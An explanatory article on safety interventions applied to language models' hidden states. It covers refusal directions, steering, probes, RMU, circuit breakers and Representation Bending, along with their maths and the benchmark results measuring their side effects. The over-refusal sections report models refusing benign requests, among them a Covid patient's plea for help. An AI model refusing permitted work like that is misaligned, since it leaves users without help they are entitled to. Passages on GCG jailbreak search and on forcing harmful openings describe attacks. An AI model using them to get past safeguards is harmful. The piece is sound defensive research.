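# Side Effects of Safety Interventions on the Internal Representations of Language Models

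## What is a safety intervention on a model's internal representations?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. To turn one into a chat assistant, developers train it further to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. Most of this training is based only on the text the model produces, but a smaller group of methods uses the model's internal representations, which are long lists of numbers it computes while processing a prompt. These numbers differ systematically between a request for a cake recipe and a request for a bomb recipe. A safety intervention on internal representations uses this difference to change the numbers or to flag harmful requests. Both kinds of intervention can also affect users whose requests are harmless.

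### Hidden states and the residual stream

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length (12,288 of them in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, then works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

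$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}$$

Here $h_t^{l}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $l$. The running sum is called the residual stream, a view of these networks that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model converts the final hidden state into a score for each item in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

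Attention draws on the whole prompt, so the last token's hidden state can carry information about the entire request, which is why researchers often take their measurements there. Each layer adds its output to a shared sum, so a vector inserted at layer 10 remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. An edit at one layer can therefore change much of the later computation, including on prompts the researchers did not consider.

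### Directions

A direction in hidden-state space is a vector of length one. The dot product of a hidden state with that vector gives how far the state extends along it. Many researchers suspect that models store concepts such as truth, sentiment or harmlessness as directions of this kind, and there is a very cheap way to look for one. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the hidden states of each set at the same layer and token position, and subtract:

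$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(x), \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\|r\|}$$

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (4, 6) and (6, 6), with mean (5, 6), and two harmless prompts give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 2). The difference between the means, $r$, is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the unit direction $\hat r$ is (0.6, 0.8). If we score each state by its dot product with $\hat r$, the harmful prompts score 7.2 and 8.4 and the harmless ones 3.0 and 2.6. Adding $r$ to the harmless state (1, 3) gives (4, 7), which scores 8.0, between the two harmful prompts.

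A benign neighbour is a harmless request that shares wording with a harmful one. If its hidden state is (3, 4), it scores 5.0. A model that refuses everything above 5.3, halfway between the two means, answers this request because its score is narrowly below the threshold. Adding a tenth of $r$ to every hidden state raises the request's score to 5.5, so the model refuses it, while the two ordinary harmless prompts stay far below the threshold. The numbers are invented, and real models have no such sharp threshold, but the example shows why people look for side effects among benign neighbours first.

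Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made the best-known use of this method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, computed a difference of means at every layer for each formatting token after the user's instruction, and used another 32 prompts of each kind to pick the most effective vector. They did this for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B IT replied that it could not provide the information because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The method has hardly changed since. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses the same subtraction with 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts.

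Such a vector needs careful interpretation, though, because a difference of means captures whatever separates the two sets of prompts on average. Harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in at least two ways, since they are harmful and the model refuses them. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction cluster mostly by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last formatting token cluster mostly by whether the model will refuse. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

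They then appended a question to each harmless instruction, asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing Qwen2-7B-Instruct's internal representations along the harmfulness direction flipped its answers from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answers at "No". So the refusal direction can make a model refuse a request that it still rates as harmless when asked.

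### Changing hidden states, or only reading them

Some interventions happen in training. The developer adds a term to the training loss that penalises the hidden states of harmful inputs, and training then alters the model's weights for good. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HiddenGuard*, a paper that proposes a token-by-token moderation system, write down the general form that such methods share. In slightly adapted notation:

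$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{benign}}}\big[L_{\text{benign}}(f_\theta(x), y)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{harmful}}}\big[L_{\text{pen}}(h_\theta(x'))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, $f_\theta(x)$ its output and $h_\theta(x')$ its hidden states. The first term is the average loss on benign examples, which rises when the model's answers to them get worse. The second is the average penalty on the hidden states of harmful inputs, which falls as those states move to where the designer wants them. For example, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses a "circuit breaker" method called Representation Rerouting, which pushes those states toward right angles to their original directions. In practice, the benign term may compare hidden states instead of outputs, using a retain set of examples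 whose states training tries to preserve.

The number $\lambda$ sets the rate of exchange. Imagine a change to the weights that lowers the penalty by 0.2 and raises the benign loss by 0.1. The total changes by $0.1 - 0.2\lambda$, so training accepts the change if $\lambda$ is above 0.5 and rejects it otherwise. More generally, write $B$ for the benign loss and $P$ for the penalty, and let $(B_1, P_1)$ and $(B_2, P_2)$ be their values at the exact minimum for $\lambda_1$ and for a larger $\lambda_2$. Each solution is the best for its own $\lambda$, so

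$$B_1 + \lambda_1 P_1 \le B_2 + \lambda_1 P_2, \qquad B_2 + \lambda_2 P_2 \le B_1 + \lambda_2 P_1.$$

Adding the two lines gives $(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(P_2 - P_1) \le 0$, hence $P_2 \le P_1$, and the first line then gives $B_1 \le B_2$. At the optimum, raising $\lambda$ can therefore never increase the penalty or reduce the benign loss. It may leave the benign loss unchanged, and all these methods are used in the hope that any increase is small. Real training stops short of the exact minimum, so these inequalities may not hold exactly. The formula also counts the benign loss only on the benign examples in the training data. A benign neighbour that resembles nothing in that data has no term of its own, even though the same weights process it.

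This kind of training rarely changes all the weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$. Because $B$ starts at zero, the model is unchanged when training begins. On GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged. The operator computes a vector such as $r$ once and adds it to the hidden states while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha r$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The operator can switch the vector off at any time. Plain steering has no benign term. It adds the same vector for every prompt, whether the prompt is about nerve gas or yoga, so the operator can limit the damage only through the choice of vector and strength.

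A probe is a small classifier that reads hidden states without changing them. In the toy example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) with a cut-off at 5.3 is a probe. To compare probes with their own penalty, Zou and colleagues trained a linear classifier and a small neural network on hidden states from harmful and benign responses. They stopped the model and substituted a refusal as soon as the classifier flagged any generated token. If the probe flags nothing, the user gets exactly the answer that the unprotected model would have given, so a probe affects benign users only through false alarms. A probe therefore looks like the safest of the three options for ordinary requests, provided it is accurate.

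All of these methods require access to hidden states, which companies that sell a model through an interface do not usually provide. Outside researchers therefore test these methods on models with downloadable weights, most often models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Measuring safety and its price

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests, often disguised, that the model fulfils. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test framework, defines it for $N$ test cases $x_i$ that try to elicit a behaviour $y$:

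$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i), y\big)$$

where $c$ is a classifier that returns 1 if the response exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Much hangs on $c$. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave the same outputs to eight common evaluators. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct under one attack, the ASR was 1.9% by one evaluator and 7.7% by another, with 5.0% by a human annotator's labels. A gap of a few points between two papers that used different evaluators is therefore close to meaningless.

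The crudest evaluators look for stock refusal phrases and count any response without one as a successful attack. Some penalties on hidden states make the model respond to harmful requests with gibberish, which these evaluators miscount as successful attacks.

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so ASR needs to be paired with a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of benign requests. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) follows the definition common among developers, in which a model over-refuses when it declines a request even though a safe and plausible answer is possible. One of its examples is a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

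The older test for over-refusal is XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023). It has 250 safe prompts, written by hand to resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. For example, it pairs "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". Llama-2-70b-chat, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. The test is easy for newer models. Cui and colleagues report that Llama-3-70b answers nearly all of the 250 safe prompts properly, and they built OR-Bench as a larger and harder replacement. They used a language model to rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones, filtered the results with a panel of three other models, and kept 80,000 safe prompts, along with 600 toxic ones to catch models that accept everything.

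A subset of about 1,000 hard prompts includes only prompts that at least three leading models had refused. Refusal rates on that subset are useful for comparing models, but they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user is refused. Models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones (rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models).

Papers on safety methods usually also report two measures of general ability. MMLU, by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), tests knowledge with four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. MT-Bench, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, is closer than MMLU to what a chat user experiences. It has 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, on tasks such as writing, coding and roleplay. A strong language model grades the answers,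 usually from 1 to 10.

A model can keep its MMLU score and still refuse many more benign requests, mainly because of how MMLU is scored. In the standard procedure, the model never writes an answer; the evaluator compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the highest. If an intervention made "I'm sorry" the most likely continuation of every question, the score would stay the same as long as the four letters kept their order. The questions also come from exams, and few are close enough to the line between harmful and harmless for a small shift to change whether the model refuses. MT-Bench would detect a refusal because its judge reads the model's reply, but its questions do not resemble harmful ones either.

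In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) applied direct preference optimisation, a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers, to two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Average MMLU accuracy barely changed, from 0.659 to 0.653, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 0.205 to 0.277. This method trains on outputs and leaves hidden states out of its loss, so the result is not evidence against representation methods in particular. However, it does mean that a steady MMLU score is not enough to show that benign users are unharmed.

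### The open questions

A developer would first want to know whether these methods harm benign behaviour, either by making answers worse or by causing extra refusals. Two possible mechanisms for such harm are representation collapse and representation shift, which Mei and colleagues argue a strong penalty can cause. In representation collapse, different inputs end up with nearly the same hidden state, so the model can no longer distinguish them. In representation shift, the whole distribution of hidden states moves away from the one the later layers were trained on. Mei and colleagues define both with formulas and thresholds, but these definitions don't show that either failure occurs or that users would notice it.

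Mei and colleagues argue that a probe that scores single tokens directly from their hidden states will often be wrong and will flag a lot of benign text. They also argue that a single module cannot judge both whole texts and single tokens well. If they are right, a probe's design and training objective matter as much as the decision to leave the hidden states unchanged.

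## How does a penalty on hidden states change a model?

In the general training loss, the penalty term can be any function of the hidden states on harmful text. RMU pulls those states to one fixed point. Representation Rerouting (RR) turns them away from their old direction, and Representation Bending pushes them as far from their old position as the rest of the loss allows. What each formula leaves out also matters, because training can change the model in any way that the loss does not penalise.

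### RMU: one random target

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, designed RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer. It does not train the model to refuse. Before training they draw a random vector $u$ with entries between 0 and 1, scale it to length one and keep it fixed. They then minimise

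$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\big\|h_\theta(x_f) - c\,u\big\|_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\big\|h_\theta(x_r) - h_{\theta_0}(x_r)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $x_f$ is a hazardous text, $x_r$ is a text from the retain set (Wikipedia articles), $\theta_0$ denotes the weights of a frozen copy of the original model, and $c$ sets the length of the target vector. Raising $\alpha$ better preserves how the model handles benign text, which is the opposite of the effect of raising the earlier $\lambda$.

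Suppose $u$ is (0.8, 0.6) and $c$ is 10, so the target is (8, 6). A harmful state at (3, 4) has a penalty of 5² + 2² = 29, and one at (6, 6) has a penalty of 4. Both penalties fall to zero only when the two states reach the same point, the target. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, show that the harmful term splits exactly into a part that moves the average state to the target and a part that draws the states together, which gives good reason to suspect that RMU causes representation collapse. A benign state has no penalty if it doesn't move, but if $\alpha$ is 1,200, moving it by just 0.1 gives a penalty of 12.

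Li and colleagues used that value of $\alpha$ for Zephyr-7B, with $c$ set to 6.5. They computed the loss at layer 7 and changed only the MLPs of layers 5 to 7. For the larger Yi-34B, they used layer 15, a $c$ of 300 and an $\alpha$ of 350. Zephyr's accuracy on four-option questions about hazardous biology fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Li and colleagues first pushed the model's hidden states along a meaningful direction, which they computed by taking the state for "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and subtracting the state for the same sentence with "an expert". Further tests showed that the benefit came from making the states longer and that the direction contributed nothing, so they replaced it with a random one. On Yi-34B, the norms (lengths) of hidden states on hazardous text rose sharply after about 200 training steps, while norms on benign biology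 and computing texts stayed close to their original values.

The direction can still affect other behaviour. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) used a vector associated with truthfulness as the target for RMU. This raised the scores of Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and the models still lost hazardous knowledge.

RMU is sensitive to the choice of $c$. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) kept $c$ at 6.5 and applied RMU to one layer of Zephyr-7B at a time. It worked at layers 3 to 10, where the original states on hazardous text have norms below 6.5, which grow towards the target. From layer 11 on, the original norms are above 6.5. They hardly changed during training, and the loss did not converge.

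A likely reason is that lengthening a state is easier than replacing it. If the target is much longer than the state $h$, the trained layers can get close by adding roughly $cu$ to the state of every harmful token. If the state is longer than the target, they must add $cu - h$, which differs for every token and has to cancel what the earlier layers added to the residual stream. Dang and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's length to a multiple of the original state's norm, $\beta\|h_{\theta_0}(x_f)\|\,u$. With $\beta = 5$, it reduced accuracy on hazardous biology by a further 15.6% on average across layers 11 to 31.

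### Representation Rerouting: a right angle to the old state

Zou and colleagues dropped the fixed target. They keep a frozen copy $M$ of the model and attach LoRA adapters to a second copy, $M_{cb}$, where "cb" stands for circuit breaker. For each step $t$ from 1 to $T$, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of harmful text $x_s$ and a batch $x_r$ from the retain set.
2. Run both batches through both copies and collect the hidden states $h_M$ and $h_{cb}$.
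3. Compute the rerouting loss on the harmful batch and the retain loss on the other:

$$L_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h_M(x_s)\cdot h_{cb}(x_s)}{\|h_M(x_s)\|\,\|h_{cb}(x_s)\|}\right), \qquad L_r = \big\|h_M(x_r) - h_{cb}(x_r)\big\|_2$$

4. Set the weights of the two losses:

$$c_s = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

5. Adjust the adapters to reduce $L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r$.

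The fraction inside $L_s$ is the cosine similarity between the old and new states. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so $L_s$ stops changing the model once the two states are at a right angle.

If training moves the harmful state (3, 4) to (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0 and the rerouting loss is zero. Moving it to (40, −30) also gives zero. So does moving it to (−3, −4), the exact opposite of the original, because the ReLU turns the cosine of −1 into 0. The rerouting loss therefore doesn't depend on the new state's norm, and it is zero for half of all possible directions. The retain loss is much stricter. If (3, 4) were a benign state, moving it to (4, −3) would give a retain loss of 7.1, and moving it to (40, −30) would give 50.2.

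The schedule favours rerouting over retention, most strongly at the start. Zou and colleagues trained for 150 steps, with $\alpha$ set to 10 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 5 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2. On Llama, the weights for rerouting and retention are 9.97 and 0.03 at the first step, 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and 5 each at the last step. Averaged over the run, retention gets about a quarter of the total weight.

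The small early weight on the retain loss is less risky than it looks, because the adapters start out with no effect and there is at first no damage to benign states to correct. The rerouting loss also can never exceed 1, while the retain loss has no upper limit, so even a small weight on the retain loss matters if a benign state drifts far. Training in this order can still disturb benign states early and pull them back later, and it pulls them back only on text like that in the retain set.

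The choice of data therefore matters a great deal. For the harmful set, Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write harmful requests and answers, and they applied the rerouting loss to the tokens of both at layers 10 and 20. The retain set contained ordinary conversations from the UltraChat dataset and XSTest, the over-refusal test, so XSTest is no longer an independent check on models trained this way.

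Llama-3 already refuses most harmful requests, so Zou and colleagues needed to make two changes to the training data. They added examples of refusals to the retain set to preserve that behaviour. They also deleted the request from some harmful examples and left only the answer, because a model that refuses seldom reaches the hidden states that accompany a harmful answer.

### Which parts of RR matter

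Zou and colleagues removed or replaced these components and measured the average ASR over six attacks, along with the MT-Bench score.

| Model | Version | Average ASR (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Full RR | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | No refusals in the retain set | 0.6 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | No answer-only harmful examples | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | New random positive target at each step | 9.7 | 8.0 |
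| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | New random target centred on zero at each step | did not converge | – |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | RMU loss | did not converge | – |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 | Full RR | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 | RMU loss | 2.8 | 7.1 |

Dropping the refusal examples made Llama harder to attack but worse at ordinary tasks. These examples contain harmful requests very similar to those in the harmful set. The retain loss holds the model's states on the refusal examples in place, while the rerouting loss disrupts its states on the harmful set. Without the refusal examples, nothing limits the disruption of states on harmful requests. The 0.3-point drop on MT-Bench suggests that some of this disruption also affects harmless conversation.

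Zou and colleagues do not explain why random positive targets work and centred ones fail, but a short calculation shows the reason. If $\hat h$ is the state scaled to length one and $\hat r$ is the random target, their squared distance is $2 - 2\,\hat h\cdot\hat r$. Training draws a new target at each step, so over many steps the loss averages $2 - 2\,\hat h\cdot\mathbb{E}[\hat r]$. For targets centred on zero, $\mathbb{E}[\hat r]$ is zero, so the average loss is 2 wherever the state points and its gradient is zero.

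Random vectors with only positive entries point in fairly similar directions. If the entries are uniform between 0 and 1, as in RMU, any two vectors have a cosine of about 0.75, and the average of many such vectors, each scaled to length 1, has a length of about 0.87. The new target at each step is therefore a noisy version of the same vector, and the successful variant is close to RMU, except that it does not fix the length.

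RMU's failure on Llama-3 was probably due to the settings. Zou and colleagues describe the target as a unit vector, and they worked partly at layer 20, where Dang and colleagues' results on Zephyr suggest that a short target would cause trouble. The RMU loss did converge on Mistral, where RMU gave a lower ASR than RR but somewhat reduced ordinary quality. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) have since trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with RMU as a baseline in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*. RMU reduced the average ASR over eight attacks from 34.0% to 10.8%, but the model lost a lot of general ability.

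### What happens to norms and directions

Zou and colleagues wrote the beginning of a harmful answer, such as a drug recipe, and had the model continue it. They compared hidden states in the original model and the version trained with RR. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, cosines and norms changed sharply from layer 10 onwards, but not at layer 5. The change appeared while the model was processing the prewritten opening, before it had generated any tokens. The norms often grew dramatically, though no term in the loss rewards this. On the opening of a bomb recipe, they rose sharply at layer 20 but not much at layer 10.

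The growth makes sense if adding something is again easier to learn than removing it. To turn (3, 4) into (4, −3), the adapters must cancel the old state completely. They could instead leave it alone and add (40, −30), which gives (43, −26). The cosine with the original is then only 0.10, so the loss has fallen by nine tenths. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any random vector is nearly at a right angle to a given state, so adding the same large vector could lower the loss on many harmful tokens.

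A large added vector would also explain why the model can no longer use the state. Attention and the MLP both rescale a hidden state to a standard size before working on it. Rescaling (43, −26) to length 5 keeps the part that comes from the original (3, 4), but shrinks it to a tenth of its former size. If this is right, RR does something quite similar to RMU, but with a direction learned in training.

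One example fits this account less well. When Zou and colleagues spelled the drug's name with hyphens, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 processed the opening normally and was disrupted only after it started writing. Norms in the later layers then rose steeply, but the cosines fell only slightly, so much of the growth must have been along the old direction. These observations come from a few prompts on two models, too few to show how often each pattern occurs.

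### Representation Bending: distance without a limit

Yousefpour and colleagues took the idea of subtracting hidden states from steering and built a training loss around it. Their data has three parts: harmless requests with answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with compliant answers. Let $M$ be the original model and $M'$ the copy with LoRA adapters. The loss has four terms:

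$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|v_s\|_2 \;-\; \alpha\|v_u\|_2 \;-\; \beta\,\overline{\cos}(A_u) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,M')$$

- $v_s = M'(x) - M(x)$ is the change in hidden states on safe text, meaning the harmless conversations and the refusals. This is the retain loss.
- $v_u$ is the same difference on harmful requests with compliant answers. The minus sign rewards a large change.
- $\overline{\cos}(A_u)$ is the average cosine between pairs of hidden states on harmful requests, whether the model refuses or complies. The minus sign rewards states that point the same way.
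- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' next-token probabilities differ on safe text.

The second term has no lower limit, so it keeps rewarding movement however far the state has already gone. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the value Yousefpour and colleagues used, moving the harmful state (3, 4) to (40, −30) contributes −25 to the loss, and moving it to (400, −300) contributes −250. Even moving it to (30, 40), which leaves its direction unchanged, contributes −22.5, while RR would give that state the full penalty of 1. Only the other terms and the end of training limit the movement. Training ends after 300 steps for Mistral-7B and 450 for Llama-3-8B. Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sometimes sensitive to its settings, especially the weights of the four terms.

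The cosine term is meant to gather the hidden states of harmful requests around one "refusal-like" direction. The link to refusal comes from the data, not the formula. The set $A_u$ also includes harmful requests that the model refuses, and the retain term holds those states near their original values. States on compliant answers can therefore align with the others most easily by turning towards the directions the model already uses when it refuses. Without the cosine term ($\beta = 0$), Llama-3-8B gave many more harmful responses. A small positive $\beta$ fixed this, and raising it further made little difference.

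The KL term counteracts the penalty on hidden states. Without it, Llama-3-8B refused more of the benign prompts in XSTest, but giving it too much weight made the model easier to attack. In the general loss, $\lambda$ controls this trade-off.

The layers also differ from RR's. Yousefpour and colleagues apply the retain term at every layer but the harmful term only from layer 20 to the last, because applying it there gave the lowest ASR in tests on Mistral-7B. They also compared Llama-3-8B's hidden states on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. Training had increased the distance between the two groups, most of all in the later layers.

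### What the model writes once its states are disrupted

Under RMU, every token of a hazardous prompt ideally ends up with the same hidden state apart from a small error, $h = cu + \epsilon$. Dang and colleagues work out what this does to the output. Let $g$ stand for all the later layers, $J$ for the matrix of its derivatives at $cu$, and $W$ for the final conversion into token scores. Then to a first approximation

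$$\text{scores} \approx W g(cu) + W J \epsilon$$

The first part is the same for every hazardous prompt, so only the error term can carry information about the question. If the errors are random with variance $\eta$ in each dimension, the scores are random too, with covariance $\eta\,W J J^\top W^\top$.

Dang and colleagues gave Zephyr-7B 3,260 questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity and recorded the highest token score at each of 30 generated tokens. These scores were generally lower after RMU than in the original model, meaning the model was less confident in its next token. They also conclude from their algebra that the model will be unsure, but the algebra doesn't quite establish this. The fixed part could strongly favour one token, and the model would then confidently produce the same nonsense every time.

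The other penalties have a similar effect when an attacker gets past the refusal. Yousefpour and colleagues asked their Llama-3-8B for a deceptive email, and it refused with high confidence in its next-token predictions. When they forced it to begin with the opening words of such an email, it continued with random tokens, and its next-token probabilities had high entropy. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and 10 bits when 1,024 tokens share it equally. Under RR, the model also often starts a harmful answer but breaks off into meaningless text before it reveals anything useful.

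Disruption can also make a model repeat itself. Li and colleagues attacked Yi-34B with GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply. The original model complied after 50 search steps. After 2,500 steps, the RMU version still only repeated fragments such as "A More". GCG uses the gradient, which measures how the output changes when a token changes, to guide its search. Dang and colleagues point out that this gradient is close to zero if every token leads to the same hidden state. Part of RMU's resistance may therefore come from making the gradient too small to guide the search, which would not hinder an attack that does not use gradients.

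Gibberish can be rare when harmful requests come without an attack. Llama-3-8B trained with Representation Bending produced it on only 3 of 320 such requests from HarmBench. Yousefpour and colleagues suspect that it is more common with Mistral-7B, which was initially less safe and needed a stronger push. Zou and colleagues suggest that a developer could use a probe to detect the disruption, stop the model and show a proper refusal message. Without this check, a harmless request that triggers the disruption would also get gibberish.

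## Does the penalty make the model worse on benign requests?

A penalty on hidden states can leave a model's performance on everyday questions almost unchanged. Most of the harm is to its handling of benign requests that resemble harmful ones, which a penalised model may refuse far more often than the original did. The 2024 tests in which RR appeared to do almost no harm contained few such requests. Later tests with more of them have often given worse results, and several groups have since found ways to reduce the damage.

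### RR looked nearly free in 2024

Zou and colleagues compared each original model with its RR version on MT-Bench and on the Open LLM benchmarks, a set of six tests of knowledge and reasoning. They also counted refusals on 500 harmless English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

| Model | MT-Bench | Open LLM average | WildChat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 | 7.60 → 7.53 | 65.4 → 65.4 | 2.0% → 3.4% |
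| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.05 → 8.00 | 68.8 → 68.3 | 2.2% → 6.2% |

The largest loss on any of the six tests was about two points, on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending for a passage. RR also did little damage outside plain chat. A version of Mistral that reads images stayed within half a point of its original scores on two image benchmarks, and Llama's score for calling software tools rose from 74.8 to 76.0. These were very good results for the time. A Mistral model trained on attacks (adversarial training) scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench and was still easier to attack than the RR version.

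The WildChat figures are less reassuring. Refusals rose from 10 to 17 out of 500 on Mistral, which could be chance, but from 11 to 31 on Llama. The counts before and after are not quite comparable, because Zou and colleagues looked for stock refusal phrases in the original models' responses, but for the RR models they also used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, which can catch gibberish. Counting gibberish as a refusal seems fair, since it is no more useful to the user.

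Later in 2024, outside researchers ran the released RR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from the full OR-Bench collection, and refusals rose from 4% to 38.5%. On 200 WildChat requests, refusals rose only from 5.5% to 9%, close to the increase Zou and colleagues reported. The OR-Bench result and Zou and colleagues' result can both be right, because the difference comes from the requests used.

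A rough calculation can reconcile the two results. If RR added 34.5 points to the refusal rate on requests that resemble OR-Bench prompts and nothing on any others, the 4-point rise on WildChat would mean that about 12% of WildChat requests resemble OR-Bench prompts. If half of a service's requests were OR-Bench-like questions about medicines, weapons or computer security, its refusal rate would rise by about 17 points.

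Zou and colleagues defended the WildChat figures by pointing to Claude 3 Opus, which refused 20.6% of the same requests. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because many of Claude's refusals concerned copyright, such as fan fiction about protected characters, and Claude refused only 9% of requests on OR-Bench. The RR model's extra refusals were different, and included a request from a user who had Covid, could barely breathe and wanted help getting treatment "without breaking the law".

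XSTest would normally have caught this, but Zou and colleagues had put it in the retain set. Yousefpour and colleagues later tested the released Llama model on XSTest and on benign prompts from WildJailbreak, which are harmless requests worded like attempts to trick a model. The XSTest score rose from 85.1 to 85.8, as one would expect after training on it. But the model answered only 52.4% of the benign WildJailbreak prompts, which were not in the retain set, down from 92.0%.

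### Later comparisons of the penalties

Yousefpour and colleagues also trained RR themselves, along with RMU and their own method, Representation Bending. In the table, higher scores are better in every column except ASR, and the general ability score is an average over eight tests.

| Model | Version | Average ASR (%) | XSTest | Benign WildJailbreak | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original | 34.0 | 85.1 | 92.0 | 67.1 |
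| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | RR, released version | 8.0 | 85.8 | 52.4 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | RR, retrained | 8.6 | 84.4 | 89.2 | 66.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | RMU | 10.8 | 76.9 | 72.4 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Representation Bending | 3.1 | 84.1 | 89.2 | 65.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Original | 60.6 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | RR, released version | 11.7 | 86.2 | 82.0 | 58.9 |
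| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | RR, retrained | 19.2 | 86.9 | 97.6 | 59.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | RMU | 16.2 | 78.4 | 90.4 | 47.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Representation Bending | 3.2 | 84.9 | 93.6 | 57.7 |

The two RR versions of Llama are the most informative pair. They share a loss function and are about equally hard to attack, but the released version answers 52.4% of the benign WildJailbreak prompts and the retrained version 89.2%, so the loss function can't be the only cause of the refusals. The retrained version used different data, including prompts from WildGuardMix, which has many queries worded like attacks. The data may not explain the whole difference, because the retrained version also had a larger multiplier on both losses (an $\alpha$ of 15 instead of 10) and more training steps (200 instead of 150). Some of its harmful training requests also came from WildJailbreak,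 which makes that test easier for the retrained models than for the released ones. On Mistral, part of the improvement came from a weaker defence, with an ASR of 19.2% instead of 11.7%.

RMU did the most damage to general ability. Llama's MT-Bench score fell from 7.84 to 4.01 and its MMLU score from 65.9 to 58.2, while its accuracy on school mathematics barely changed (74.5 to 73.5). Yousefpour and colleagues had trained RMU on harmful requests of all kinds. RMU did narrower damage when used for its original purpose, removing specific hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues, who introduced RMU, found that Zephyr-7B's average MMLU score fell only slightly. The model kept its general knowledge of biology and computer science but lost its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, the benign subjects closest to what they were removing.

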